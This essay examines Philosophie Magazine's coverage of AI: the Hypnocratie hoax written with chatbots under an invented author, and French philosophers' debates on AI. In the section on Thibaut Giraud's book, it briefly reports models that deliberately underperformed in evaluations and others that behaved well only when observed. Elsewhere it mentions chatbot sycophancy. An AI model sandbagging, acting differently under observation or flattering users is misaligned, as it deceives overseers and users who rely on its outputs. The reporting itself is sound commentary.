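# Philosophie Magazine on artificial intelligence under Alexandre Lacroix

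## What has Philosophie Magazine published on AI, and whom did it ask?

Philosophie Magazine is a French magazine that presents philosophy to general readers. It launched in 2006, and Alexandre Lacroix has edited it from the start, according to Speakers Academy's *Alexandre Lacroix*, a speakers' bureau profile. The magazine won awards for best new magazine of the year in 2006 and magazine of the year in 2010. It has a German edition, which Lacroix advises. Judging by its issue numbers, it comes out about ten times a year.

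Lacroix, who comes from Poitiers and turned fifty in 2025, writes novels and essays. He studied economics, took a master's in philosophy at the Sorbonne and graduated from Sciences Po, the Paris university for political science, where he now teaches creative writing and political humanities. *Alexandre Lacroix*, a biography from his Mexican publisher, Herder, credits him with more than twenty books for adults and eight for children, and with co-founding a writing school, Les Mots. Lacroix, who edits the magazine's AI coverage, therefore earns part of his living by writing and teaching writing, which chatbots now also do.

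Lacroix is also a prolific journalist. *Alexandre Lacroix*, a page on the French journal and magazine portal Cairn.info, lists 631 articles under his name. The co-authors it names have little to do with AI. They include the anthropologist Philippe Descola and the philosophers Catherine Malabou and Byung-Chul Han. Lacroix probably interviewed most of his listed co-authors rather than writing with them.

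### ChatGPT and the philosophy class

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary prose to questions or instructions a user types. The American company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022. Google announced a rival, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Meta released its LLaMA model to selected researchers on 24 February. By that spring, after LLaMA's code leaked, other developers were releasing their own open-source chatbots. This chronology comes from *Enseignement de la philosophie et intelligence artificielle* (Le Coquil, 2023), a teaching pack by a regional inspector of philosophy teaching.

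A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might follow. The training procedure compares this prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them. To answer a question, the finished model selects a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Companies also train the model on sample conversations and human ratings so that it answers a question, when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. Generative AI is the wider term for software that produces text, images or other content on request.

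Nobody writes a grammar or a list of facts into such a program, which makes it hard to say what it has learned. In November 2023, Le Coquil told lycée pupils that AI was less an intelligence than "an immense memory" of everything people say online. That description is less convincing now, and it was never quite right, since a model does not look up its answers in a stored copy of the web. In *Robots parleurs*, a review of a French book on these models, Anselin (2026) writes that the new systems seem to build an internal representation of what they are talking about, where critics had seen only a random repetition of learned fragments. Anselin still asks in what sense the result counts as language.

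ChatGPT quickly became a concern for philosophy teachers in France. French pupils study philosophy in the last year of the lycée, and their main exercise is the dissertation, an essay that turns a question into a problem and argues it through. Teachers who tried ChatGPT told their inspectors that they were stunned by its prose, which some rated above that of many of their pupils. They feared that they could not spot machine-written homework or mark it fairly, and that pupils would stop thinking for themselves. Copying from homework websites had been a problem for about twenty-five years, and many teachers had already stopped setting essays to write at home, but a teacher who suspected copying from a website could at least hope to find the original.

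Le Coquil had a further objection, which would hold even if every pupil admitted to using AI. He gave his audience a passage from Plato's *Republic* in which Socrates says that education turns the soul around so that it can use a power it already has, rather than putting knowledge into it like sight into blind eyes. In a second passage, Pierre Hadot, a historian of ancient philosophy, describes philosophy in antiquity as an effort to transform a person, before Christianity and the medieval schools made it mainly a matter of theory. On this view, an essay matters for what writing it does to the writer, so a flawless dissertation from a machine is worth nothing to the pupil who hands it in.

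This argument has lasted better than Le Coquil's other complaint, that chatbots string together stereotyped opinions and cannot frame a philosophical problem, because it does not depend on how good the machine is. He was wary even of a compromise in which pupils criticise a chatbot's answer. But his argument is about learners. It is less relevant to most readers of a general magazine, adults who can already write and reason and want to know whether to let a program help.

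### Four items, April 2024 to December 2025

The French defence ministry's online library catalogue lists four items on AI from Philosophie Magazine. Each record gives a title, page numbers, subject headings and a summary of a few sentences. The descriptions below are based on those summaries, not on the articles themselves. The summaries are probably close to the magazine's own wording, since two of them use "we", like the introductory lines that editors print above an article.

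Chabot (2024), in *L'IA va-t-elle rendre le langage payant ?*, asked whether AI will make people pay for language. Thirteen months later, the magazine published an interview by its editor, Lacroix (2025), *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts*. The largest item is Philosophie magazine's *L'IA et moi* (2025), or "AI and me", a dossier, which is a group of articles on one theme that forms the main feature of an issue. At the end of 2025, Nicolas (2025) looked back to the seventeenth century in *Descartes au pays des androïdes*. The last column of the table sorts the four items by theme (thought, creativity, work or truth).

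| Issue | Date | Pages | Form | Item | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | April 2024 | 22–25 | Essay | Chabot on paying for language | Thought, work |
| 189 | May 2025 | 18–22 | Interview | Lacroix with Andrea Colamedici | Creativity, truth |
| 192 | September 2025 | 42–67 | Dossier | Philosophie magazine, "L'IA et moi" | Work |
| 195 | December 2025 | 76–81 | Article | Nicolas on Descartes and androids | Thought |

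Pascal Chabot is a philosopher of technology who teaches at IHECS, a college in Brussels, according to Internet Festival's *Chabot Pascal* (2023). The books that Cairn.info's *Pascal Chabot* lists include *Global burn-out* (2013), *Exister, résister* (2017) and *Avoir le temps* (2021), whose titles refer to exhaustion, resistance and time rather than AI. He had already appeared in 2022 in Philonomist, the magazine's sister publication on work and business, in a piece on whether manual work could save people from burnout.

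The catalogue gives Chabot's question and his topic, the future of reading and writing in the age of ChatGPT, but not his answer. No book or talk of his that sets out the argument has turned up, so his reasoning is unknown too. The question can still be explained. People have long paid for particular texts, such as a newspaper or a lawyer's letter, but not for the ability to put a sentence together, which is free to use once learned. AI companies sell something like that ability, by subscription to individuals and by volume of text to other businesses. If office workers come to write all their letters and reports this way, they will be paying for a skill that they used to have themselves.

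The question could also be read the opposite way, since readers might start to pay extra for sentences that a person wrote once machine-made text costs almost nothing. Both readings fit the librarians' headings for the essay, which include cognitive linguistics and the economics of technology. The first reading, in which people pay to use language, has an obvious difficulty, because companies cannot charge much for what others give away. In 2023 Le Coquil was already pointing to Koala, an open-source chatbot from researchers at Berkeley that performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Somebody has to pay for the computing power to run such a program, but that is far from charging people to use language. The worry about skill is harder to dismiss, because people can lose the habit of writing whether or not the service is free.

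The May 2025 interview is about *Hypnocratie*, a philosophy book that Colamedici, an Italian thinker and publisher, produced with AI under an invented author's name. The interview relates to creativity, because its title praises AI as a tool for building concepts, and to truth, because readers believed the author was real.

In "L'IA et moi", the magazine turned to its readers' own habits. The introduction describes a reaction to new technology that the editors clearly expect readers to recognise, first with the web, then email, the smartphone, social networks and now AI. People resist and are a little lazy, then sense that they will have to relearn how to work and fit the tool into their days. The editors ask how to do this wisely and with the necessary distance.

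Before they ask that question, the editors have already assumed that people will adopt AI, and only how they will do so remains open. Reluctance appears next to laziness, so the scene has no obvious place for someone who has thought about AI and decided against it, though the articles that follow may well make room for one. The editors also put AI at the end of a series of office and household tools, but a chatbot supplies the words, whereas email carries words that the sender has written. Le Coquil's objection about what writing does to the writer therefore applies strongly to a program that drafts the message, but not to email.

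The "moi" in the title also reflects the dossier's focus on the individual. The librarians filed it under the psychological side of AI, and its introduction stays with one person and their working day. The summary of Courrier international's *Intelligence artificielle, fini de rire* (2023), a five-article dossier published in a French weekly two years earlier, instead covers matters for governments and companies. It opens with the possibility that generative AI might overtake us, then turns to a call by thousands of technology figures for a moratorium, risks for security and privacy, and bans on ChatGPT in Italy and China. These topics are close to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control over them. AI safety does not appear in any of the four Philosophie Magazine summaries.

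The magazine's choice had some merit. By September 2025 no moratorium had come, and many readers had AI in their working lives whether they liked it or not. Advice about how to use a tool was more practical for them than a call for a global pause, which they could do very little about. Still, it is difficult to keep a distance from something one has already agreed to use, and the introduction does not explain how readers would recognise when it is wiser not to use AI.

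According to its summary, Ariane Nicolas's December 2025 article presents the modern android as a figure that draws on Descartes, who compared living bodies to machines, and considers whether he can help make sense of AI. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place. But he thought it could never arrange its words to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human being can. His second test was that a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, because it would lack reason, which serves in every kind of situation.

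Chatbots now pass Descartes's first test, which he thought no machine could pass. A Cartesian must therefore accept either that the free use of language is a poorer sign of reason than Descartes believed, or that these programs have some share in reason. One could turn to the second test and look for things that chatbots cannot do, but there are fewer of these as the systems improve. Le Coquil's 2023 reading list for teachers included the *Discourse* and two of Descartes's letters, one to the Marquess of Newcastle and one to Henry More. It is unclear whether Nicolas also discussed the language test, since the summary mentions the comparison of bodies with machines but not the test.

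### Gaps in the record

Very little is certain about the magazine's coverage in 2023, when the French argument over ChatGPT began. On 29 March of that year, Frédéric Druillole posted a link headed "Philomag: IA et ChatGPT" on the blog of a French particle-physics project, so the magazine's website carried something on the subject within four months of ChatGPT's release (Druillole, 2023, in *Philomag*). There is no known record of an AI dossier or special issue in print that year. The magazine publishes ten issues a year, so about a dozen came out between the launch of ChatGPT and Chabot's essay.

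The print magazine may still have covered AI in some of them. The defence ministry's librarians were cataloguing press features on the subject by April 2023, as their entry for Courrier international shows, so they might have included a large dossier in Philosophie Magazine if there had been one. But they choose items for their own readers and could easily have left out a column or a short interview. They may have left out items from later years too. For instance, Cairn.info credits Colamedici with two articles, but the catalogue has only the one interview. The list ends in December 2025, so the magazine's coverage in 2026 is unknown.

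The records name two people who are not on the magazine's staff list of editors, Chabot, who teaches in Brussels, and Colamedici, an Italian. Neither is a French academic, but that may be an accident of what the librarians wrote down, because the record for the dossier "L'IA et moi" names no contributors. The dossier accounts for 26 of the 41 pages in the table, though the catalogue lists it as 16 pages without explaining the difference. Any French philosophers, scientists or engineers whom the magazine consulted on AI could well be in that dossier.

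## Why did the magazine publish a book written with AI under an invented name?

Philosophie Magazine had a financial stake in *Hypnocratie*, the book discussed in its May 2025 interview, because it had bought the French rights. The book is a short work by Andrea Colamedici on political power in the digital age. Its invented author was Jianwei Xun, supposedly a philosopher from Hong Kong.

### An unknown philosopher from Hong Kong

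Colamedici runs Tlon, a publishing house he founded with Maura Gancitano. Tlön is also an imaginary planet in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a secret society compiles the planet's encyclopaedia and the real world starts to imitate it. The Italian text of the book, *Ipnocrazia*, dates from 2024. Colamedici told the Argentine newspaper La Nación that the first printing was 70 numbered copies. The book went on general sale on 15 January 2025, with Xun credited as author and Colamedici as translator.

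Xun's profile on Academia.edu, a site where researchers share papers, listed a background in political philosophy and media studies at "Dublin University" and years of advising global institutions on "strategic narratives". Limón (2025) quotes the profile in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, an article for the Spanish newspaper El País. The profile contradicts Colamedici's claim in a later interview, El Cronista's *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA*, that he had invented no story for Xun and that the name was an empty container which readers filled for themselves.

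Xun also resembled a real and popular author, Byung-Chul Han, who was born in Seoul, lives in Berlin and writes short books about digital power, including *Infocracy*. Xun supposedly lived in Berlin too. Colamedici may not have had Han in mind, but readers who knew Han's books had less reason to find Xun odd.

*Hipnocracia*, the Spanish edition (Xun, 2025), describes hypnocracy as the first regime to act directly on consciousness. It multiplies stories until people lose their hold on reality and carry on with their lives in a "functional trance", so it has no need to control bodies or repress thoughts. In the book's account, Donald Trump empties words of meaning by repeating them, while Elon Musk fills people's heads with promises that never come true. Both men invent crises and offer themselves as the solution, as when Musk warns of an AI apocalypse and presents himself as humanity's guardian.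 Social media hypnotize people automatically, with every notification acting as a trigger and every feed as a personal session.

Much of this is metaphor. The introduction offers no way to tell a hypnotised person from a distracted one, and it claims that critics are in the trance too, because their opposition feeds the system. If both agreement and dissent confirm a theory, no evidence can count against it. The book also contains a more modest, plausible idea, that a politician can gain by putting out so many conflicting stories that people give up checking them, but this was not new. Cooley's essay on the affair, *Authored Intelligence*, notes that the thesis would be familiar to readers of Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981).

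The first chapter gives the "Berlin Experiment" as an example. According to the chapter, researchers at the Freie Universität in Berlin published a partly AI-written philosophy book in December 2023 under the name of Hiroshi Tanaka, an invented Japanese scholar. Thirty recruits documented the story or helped to spread it. Over six months, critics reviewed the book, academics cited it and people developed theories about Tanaka's life, until the team revealed the truth at a public event.

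The Berlin Experiment is probably an invention too. It matches Colamedici's own project almost point by point, and the German title of Tanaka's book, *Die digitale Dämmerzustand*, has the wrong article, an unlikely mistake for researchers in Berlin. Colamedici later said that he had scattered strange details through the text like the crumbs in Hansel and Gretel. At least one publisher, Sutherland House Books, seems to have missed this clue, since its description of the English edition, *Hypnocracy*, presents the experiment as real.

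### Success and disclosure

The idea spread quickly. On 14 February 2025, at a round table in Cannes on AI and democracy, Gianluca Misuraca of the organisation Inspiring Futures presented hypnocracy as a new form of manipulation. Two weeks later, in an Italian review titled *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*, Cimatti (2025) welcomed Xun as someone who, at last, was not complaining about AI or terrified of it. Le Figaro interviewed the imaginary philosopher. El País covered the Cannes debate on 26 March and drew on parts of the book. Le Grand Continent, a French journal of geopolitics, printed twenty pages by Xun in a volume on war and territory in the age of AI.

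The book also sold well for a work of philosophy. It went through three reprints in two months and was among Italy's twenty best-selling essays, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's report *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025).

The Italian weekly L'Espresso and the journal Le Grand Continent both revealed Xun's identity on 4 April 2025. L'Espresso did so in an article by its editor-in-chief, Sabina Minardi, and Le Grand Continent in an interview in which "Xun" explained that he was a collaboration between Colamedici and AI systems. Le Grand Continent's *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025), a notice for a later debate, says the journal revealed Xun's identity that day and does not mention L'Espresso. It is unclear which was first.

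Most early reports say a journalist exposed the hoax. According to Limón, Minardi uncovered the invention after several failed attempts to interview Xun. EFE adds that the writing had made her suspicious, and La Nación reports that Colamedici confessed when cornered. But Colamedici told El Cronista that he scheduled the disclosure himself and that Minardi had been involved since late December, before the book was in the shops.

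Some evidence supports the claim that Colamedici planned the disclosure. The Berlin Experiment, which closely resembles the hoax, ends with a public confession. The typesetter's stamp on the Spanish edition is dated 27 March, eight days before the disclosure, and the table of contents already lists an "epilogue to the international edition", which could be the explanation of the project that Colamedici promised in L'Espresso. He must also have spoken to Le Grand Continent before 4 April for its interview to appear that day. But none of this shows that Minardi was in on the plan, and Colamedici had an obvious reason to prefer a story in which nobody caught him.

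### How Colamedici used the chatbots

Colamedici told L'Espresso that the book began with an article by Nadia Urbinati, who wrote that Trump was catalysing something new and still unnamed. He wanted a word other than "fascism", which he thinks people now use so freely that it stops them thinking.

He worked with Claude, a chatbot from the American company Anthropic, and with ChatGPT. Working alone, he first developed some ideas from his earlier books. Then he gave them to the chatbots, asked both to attack his claims, and set their positions against each other and against his. He had noticed that chatbots tend to agree with the user, whom the companies treat as a customer to pamper, and he considered this the opposite of thinking. The tendency is real, and AI researchers call it sycophancy. It comes partly from training on human ratings, because people often rate answers that agree with them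 more highly.

The word "hypnocracy" came out of these conversations, and Colamedici says he cannot tell whether he or a machine thought of it. He is equally vague about who wrote the text. Language Log's *Jianwei Xun*, a blog post by the China scholar Victor Mair, says that two AI platforms wrote the book, while MOW's *Truffa o genialata?*, an Italian defence of the project, says that Colamedici wrote it and AI only helped.

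Colamedici's later comments favour the second view. He told El Cronista that a book written by AI turns out to be nonsense, but that AI is extraordinary when you show it something you have written and ask what does not work, which is what a good editor does. If he used AI this way, he is the author in the usual sense, and the phrase "distributed philosophical entity" on Xun's website is mostly publicity. If the chatbots supplied much of the argument and prose, the website is more accurate, but he also hid more from his readers. One could tell which it was from the drafts and chat records.

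They would also help to judge a complaint by the philosopher Rudi Capra. In *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, Capra (2026) says the essay was meant to promote critical awareness but was written without any. This seems unfair if Colamedici really worked by asking two chatbots to harshly criticize his ideas. Capra does not discuss that method, though the only evidence for it is Colamedici's word.

### The French rights

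According to the catalogue summary of the interview by Lacroix, the "genesis" and reception of *Hypnocratie* astonished the magazine so much that it acquired the French rights. The book, according to the summary, brilliantly raises the question of whether a philosophical text written with AI can have a global influence. The story around the book therefore seems to have attracted the magazine at least as much as its thesis about Trump and Musk. The book was also an attractive purchase because it had sold well in Italy and had already appeared in the French press.

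No source gives the date of the contract, what the magazine knew when it signed, or the day its edition went on sale. La Nación reported, about a week after the disclosure, that Philosophie Magazine Éditeur, the magazine's book imprint, had already translated the book into French. A week is very little time to buy and translate even a short book, which suggests that the deal came before 4 April. But if "genesis" in the summary means the work with chatbots, the magazine knew about them when it bought the rights. It could have signed before the disclosure and still known about the chatbots if Colamedici told it in confidence. Or it may have bought the book within days of the disclosure, and La Nación may have been describing an unfinished translation.

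The summary describes Colamedici as a thinker inspired by Borges and the situationists. The situationists were a group of radical artists and writers, active mainly in France in the 1950s and 1960s, who turned the images and slogans of the mass media against their makers. One of them, the Italian Gianfranco Sanguinetti, set a close precedent for Xun in 1975. He published a cynical plan for saving capitalism under the name "Censor", let the Italian press guess which prominent figure had written it, and then admitted that Censor did not exist. French readers who knew this history would have seen Colamedici's project as part of a tradition, as he does himself.

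The interview's title, which calls AI an extraordinarily powerful tool for building concepts, would also have sounded familiar. In *What Is Philosophy?* (1991), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari defined philosophy as the art of forming, inventing and fabricating concepts. Colamedici similarly told La Nación that philosophy's task is to make concepts that help people understand their situation. By this definition, a machine that helps build concepts is helping with philosophy's central task, unlike one that tidies prose or finds quotations.

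Still, the magazine was interviewing the creator of a book it was selling or about to sell, and the interview's title praised his method. The magazine was open about its interest in the book, since the summary mentions the purchase. But the title reflects only the positive side of Colamedici's view. He told La Nación that AI tools were "predatory", that scientific non-profit projects had become gigantic money-making machines, and that these could dull people's minds with an illusion of knowledge. It is unclear whether Lacroix raised any of this with him.

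### Was the secrecy justified?

Limón was wrong to write that hiding AI's part in the book violated EU law, a claim Cooley repeats with the qualifier "apparently". The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but that rule was not due to apply until 2 August 2026, more than a year after AI's part in the book was revealed. The rule also exempts text that has had human review and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility. A book that Colamedici edited and Tlon published would probably be exempt.

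On the moral complaint, readers of Mair's post argued that Xun was simply a pen name, like Mark Twain, and one recalled Carmen Mola, a Spanish novelist who turned out in 2021 to be three men. Mair replied that the use of AI made this case different. But the invented life seems a bigger problem than the AI. A pen name only hides who the author is, whereas Xun's profile gave people false reasons to trust him, such as his years of advising global institutions. Colamedici chose Hong Kong because he saw it as a border territory between East and West, so Xun also gained the authority of an outside observer. Another reader objected that false claims to a minority background exploit the people who really have one. Colamedici says he took care to avoid stereotypes, but a respectful portrait can still mislead people about where the ideas come from.

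Mair also asked who is responsible for such a book if, say, it defames somebody. That is fairly easy to answer, because Colamedici created it and his company published it. Cooley is less troubled. She draws on Michel Foucault's essay "What Is an Author?", which describes an author's name as a way to group texts, guide how they are read and show who is accountable. She thinks we are too attached to such names, and finds it revealing that a false author caused more alarm than the manipulation described in the book. But one can object to both, and a false biography is much easier to correct than manipulation.

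Colamedici's main defence is that the hoax put the book's thesis into practice. He told L'Espresso that he never wanted to show up the newspapers, but wanted readers to be able to test the book's concepts immediately on the story surrounding it. But anyone who read it before 4 April did not know there was anything to test. According to the book, participants in the Berlin Experiment did know that they were part of a performance, and this knowledge made the episode an exercise in staying lucid. When El Cronista put it to Colamedici that he had used the methods he condemned, he called this a paradox and said that paradoxes are useful today because they bring out the absurdity of our situation.

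The hoax showed that reviewers, journalists and conference speakers would accept an author on the basis of a website and a short biography. That is a useful warning, but it can be explained without a trance, since people trust authors' biographies because most of them are true. The episode even counts against the strong version of the thesis, that competing stories leave people no fixed point to rely on, because less than three months after the book went on sale, the press reported that Xun was an invention, Colamedici confirmed it and El País withdrew its article.

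A better argument for secrecy is that it protected the book from prejudice. Had Colamedici announced the chatbots in January, reviewers might have discussed little else. He told La Nación that it would hurt him if people who had valued the book's ideas now dismissed them because of their origin. Hiding a work's origin so that people judge it on its merits is respectable, and orchestras do it when they audition players behind a screen. But Colamedici also gave his invented author a false career. A plain pseudonym, with a note that the author would come forward in the spring, would have served the purpose.

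The secrecy should also have ended in April, but it continued for some buyers. In its listing for an English edition of *Hypnocracy* dated 28 October 2025, the bookseller BooksCloud still introduces Xun as a Hong Kong-born philosopher. It may simply have copied old publicity.

Whether AI can help to make a good concept is a separate question. Emilio Carelli, the director of L'Espresso, asked whether it matters that AI helped to write the book if its theses are right, or have at least started a serious debate. AI's involvement does not matter for the quality of an argument, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. It matters more for reported facts, such as those of the Berlin Experiment, because readers depend on the author's honesty.

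Colamedici cites the concept's success as evidence that it is good. Commentators applied it to Trump, Giorgia Meloni and Javier Milei, and the French Wiktionary added an entry. This shows that people found the word handy, but a catchy word can spread widely without explaining much, and the mystery about its author helped this one spread. Deleuze and Guattari complained in 1991 that marketing and advertising had taken over the word "concept".

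Colamedici's method of giving a chatbot a draft and asking for the strongest objections is a better argument for AI than the book is. Any reader of the magazine could try it without inventing a philosopher. He dropped the secrecy for his next book under Xun's name, *Prompt Thinking*. rile*books' *Jianwei Xun*, a bookshop page for that book, calls Xun fictional and says that *Hypnocracy* was written with the assistance of AI.

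Philosophie Magazine also disclosed the use of AI in its interview, so readers who first heard of *Hypnocratie* there knew how Colamedici had made it. In June 2025 Le Grand Continent announced a public debate on the affair and asked whether the "absence of a human author" made the hypothesis even more accurate, although its own interview had named the human author two months earlier. It listed Jianwei Xun as a speaker, with a panel that included the French philosophers Anne Alombert and Daniel Andler.

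## How does this coverage compare with the wider French debate on AI?

Anne Alombert and Daniel Andler, the two French philosophers on that panel, both think that talk of intelligent machines misleads people. Alombert reaches this view by asking what the machines do to human minds, and Andler by asking what human intelligence is and why a machine would lack it.

### Remedy and poison

Alombert begins her critique in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, a 2025 essay for the online journal La Vie des idées, by arguing that phrases like "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" attribute human faculties to commercial products. She takes the point from Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology, who wrote in 1958 that people imagine robots as doubles of themselves with a soul and a separate existence, although people design, build and use them. Georges Canguilhem,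 who supervised Simondon's thesis, added a political criticism in 1980. He said that scientists had good reasons to compare brains with computers, but that advertisers had taken over the comparison, which now hid the people making decisions behind an anonymous machine.

In March 2023, Elon Musk and other signatories of an open letter warned that "digital minds" might threaten humanity's future. Alombert considers the letter part of the same mythology. She thinks the signatories posed the problem badly, though she does not deny that the technology carries risks. In her view, generative AI is part of a new industrial revolution that automates mental work as earlier ones automated manual work, so people should ask what this automation does to minds and societies.

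Alombert looks for an answer in Plato's *Phaedrus*. In its Egyptian myth, the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a remedy for forgetfulness. Thamus objects that people who rely on writing will stop using their memories and will recite things they do not understand. Plato's word for writing, *pharmakon*, means both remedy and poison. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler extended the idea to technology in general, and his view that a technology is both remedy and poison for the mind is called the pharmacological critique. Alombert thinks a chatbot takes over more than writing did, because writing stored what people knew, while a chatbot also composes the sentences. Composing exercises memory and imagination together, since a writer draws on experience and pictures a reader.

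She also fears that culture will become uniform. She argues that a language model favours what is likely, and so filters out the odd and original expressions from which new styles and ideas grow. Its output then goes online and into the training data of later models. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) discusses this loop, and Alombert cites a paper in *Nature* which found that models get worse when trained on machine-made text.

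The loop is a real problem, but the claim about originality is too strong. A model predicts each word from everything before it, including an unusual request, so words that are each likely can form an unusual text. In spring 2026, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 previously unknown security flaws in Firefox. Averaging what people had already written would not have found them. Uniformity is more plausible in everyday writing, where millions of people ask for the same kind of letter and accept the first version.

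Alombert's views on truth are close to the idea of hypnocracy. She distinguishes disinformation, in which someone believes a falsehood, from a general distrust in which people no longer believe anything because any text or video might be machine-made. When distrust is general, liars lose their power, but so does everyone else, because people need some trust to exchange anything.

Lemoine asked her why, if technology is both remedy and poison, she had called her latest book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity"). She replied that the stupidity is a collective loss of meaning, as when mediocre machine-made songs flood music platforms. Calling the machines themselves stupid, she said, would make as little sense as asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She thinks the algorithms could be remedy or poison, but become poison in the hands of companies that seek only profit.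 She prefers Wikipedia, where contributors check and argue over each other's text, and a tool she helped develop that transcribes videos so researchers can search them by keyword. She would also stop chatbots from saying "I", because the pronoun encourages users to confide in a product.

The magazine's documented questions partly overlap with Alombert's. Chabot's essay, on reading and writing in the age of ChatGPT, concerns almost exactly what she thinks is at stake. The introduction to "L'IA et moi" is about how one person can fit the tool wisely into a working day, an approach she would object to. She told Lemoine that whether the tool is a remedy or a poison does not depend only on how people use it, because companies have already decided what it does and how it makes money. If a chatbot is designed to create dependence, using it carefully does not change that design.

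### Problems and situations

Andler, a mathematician as well as a philosopher, has followed AI since 1970, when he attended a seminar at Berkeley taught by the AI critic Hubert Dreyfus. He learned there that proving a machine cannot think is much harder than he had supposed. Around 2023, Florian Forestier interviewed him for the *Revue politique et parlementaire* about his book *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine : la double énigme*.

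Andler's main argument rests on a distinction between problems and situations. Suppose a colleague arrives at a meeting in tears. The people in the room sense at once what matters, without being given a list of relevant facts. An AI researcher might ask for those facts and promise to model the right response. But Andler says that whoever supplies them has already done the intelligent part, which was to turn the situation into a problem. He therefore thinks that AI can only solve problems and that a sense of situations is out of its reach in principle.

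This argument was stronger when people had to type everything a program knew into a box. In Regards' *L'IA rend fou*, a debate between two French mathematicians in July 2026, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien describes AI agents that run tasks on a computer, change files and operate other software. An agent that has to repair a large program must find out for itself which of thousands of lines matter. That setting is much more limited than a room with a weeping colleague in it, but the task includes some of the work that Andler reserved for people. Andler also explained to Forestier a technical objection from the American critic Gary Marcus, which has held up less well. Marcus held that neural networks are badly suited to structures that combine parts by rule, as language does, yet today's models handle natural languages, programming languages and mathematical notation.

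Andler's list of nearer dangers does not depend on any of this. He agreed with Forestier about the dangers of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and added threats to jobs and the loss of skills. He also doubts that a deep-learning system will ever be able to justify its decisions. If an insurer's program advises against a contract and the customer asks why, the true answer is that the program compared the case with an immense number of earlier ones, in a way that no human concept captures.

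Alexandre Gefen and Philippe Huneman start from the same opacity in *Philosophy of AI* (2024), their introduction to an issue of the journal Intellectica. They argue that generative AI raises unprecedented philosophical problems because it both relies on statistical representations of the world that people can no longer understand and converses well enough to give an illusion of agency and consciousness. They conclude that the open questions go well beyond ethics and include the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of mind and aesthetics.

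Philosophie Magazine's items fit this wider range better than they fit Andler's list. Lacroix's interview about *Hypnocratie* raises questions of authorship and knowledge. Nicolas's article on Descartes and androids belongs to the philosophy of mind, and Andler too counts Descartes among the distant ancestors of AI. None of the four summaries mentions surveillance, but they are only a few sentences long, so the items themselves may still discuss it.

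### Against the sceptics

Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher known on YouTube as Monsieur Phi, thinks some of his compatriots have dismissed language models too quickly. In his 2025 book *La Parole aux machines*, he particularly criticizes the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven, author of *L'Esprit artificiel* (2024), and the engineer Luc Julia, author of *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist", 2019). Anselin reviewed Giraud's book for La Vie des idées in May 2026.

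After taking part in a test involving a philosophy paper written by an AI, Enthoven concluded that a machine could never do philosophy. The person who graded the paper disagrees, and told Alexandre Gilbert, a Times of Israel blogger, that Giraud had shown that AI can frame philosophical problems better than some teachers or students. In any case, one weak paper would not have been enough to support Enthoven's conclusion. Giraud points out that people often discover what a model can do only when somebody finds the right instruction. Because the possible instructions are practically endless, it is very hard to prove that a model cannot do something. He also accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of first saying that no machine will ever perform a given task and then, when one does, claiming a difference that nobody can put into words.

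Giraud's best evidence on understanding comes from chess. Researchers trained a model on games recorded only as lists of moves in standard notation. They found artificial neurons whose activity varied with whether a piece stood on a particular square. To test whether this was a coincidence, they changed those neurons' values, and the model then chose moves that made sense if the piece was absent. The model had therefore built something like a board from the lists and used it to play.

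The experiment also bears on Alombert's argument. Following Simondon, she says that a pocket calculator gets the same result as a person by a different process, so one must examine a machine's internal operations rather than trust its output. The chess researchers examined those operations and found that the model did more than repeat common sequences. They did not show that it plays as a person does, so Simondon's warning about the calculator still applies. But their findings make it harder to maintain that the model only produces plausible strings of signs.

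Giraud is a functionalist, so he defines a mental state by what it does, that is, by its links with behaviour and other mental states, rather than by what it is made of. He uses this view against the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that programs do not understand language. Giraud answers that Searle considered only the man, when the understanding would belong to the whole system of man, room and rulebook. Anselin regrets that the book leaves out Michel Bitbol, who ties thought to a living body. Anselin also cites Éloïse Boisseau's warning that people see intelligence in a machine's output that actually comes from what they do with it.

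The book also covers alignment, techniques for making AI systems behave as their designers intend and in ways compatible with human interests. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in Claude that correspond to themes or habits. When they altered some of these, the model began to flatter its user or to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge compulsively. Similar methods might one day help researchers curb lying or manipulation. That would be useful, because some of the models Giraud discusses deliberately did badly in evaluations, and others complied with human values only when they were observed.

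Giraud distinguishes between autonomy in choosing means, in choosing goals and in changing one's values, and says language models have some degree of all three. Anselin objects that Giraud elsewhere calls these models simulators with no intentions of their own. He thinks it would be more accurate to describe a model as a complex statistical system whose results become unpredictable when conditions change than as a machine with secret aims. But he concedes that the two could be similar in practice, including in how dangerous they are.

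### Loss of control and extinction

Anselin's concession weakens a common French argument against worrying about AI. Cédric Villani, the mathematician who wrote a 2018 report on AI for the French president, told Regards that a program "wants nothing" and is only a formula. He may be right, but an agent can delete the wrong files without wanting anything. People can lose control of a system that has no mind, so the signatories of the 2023 letter could have made their case without the phrase "digital minds".

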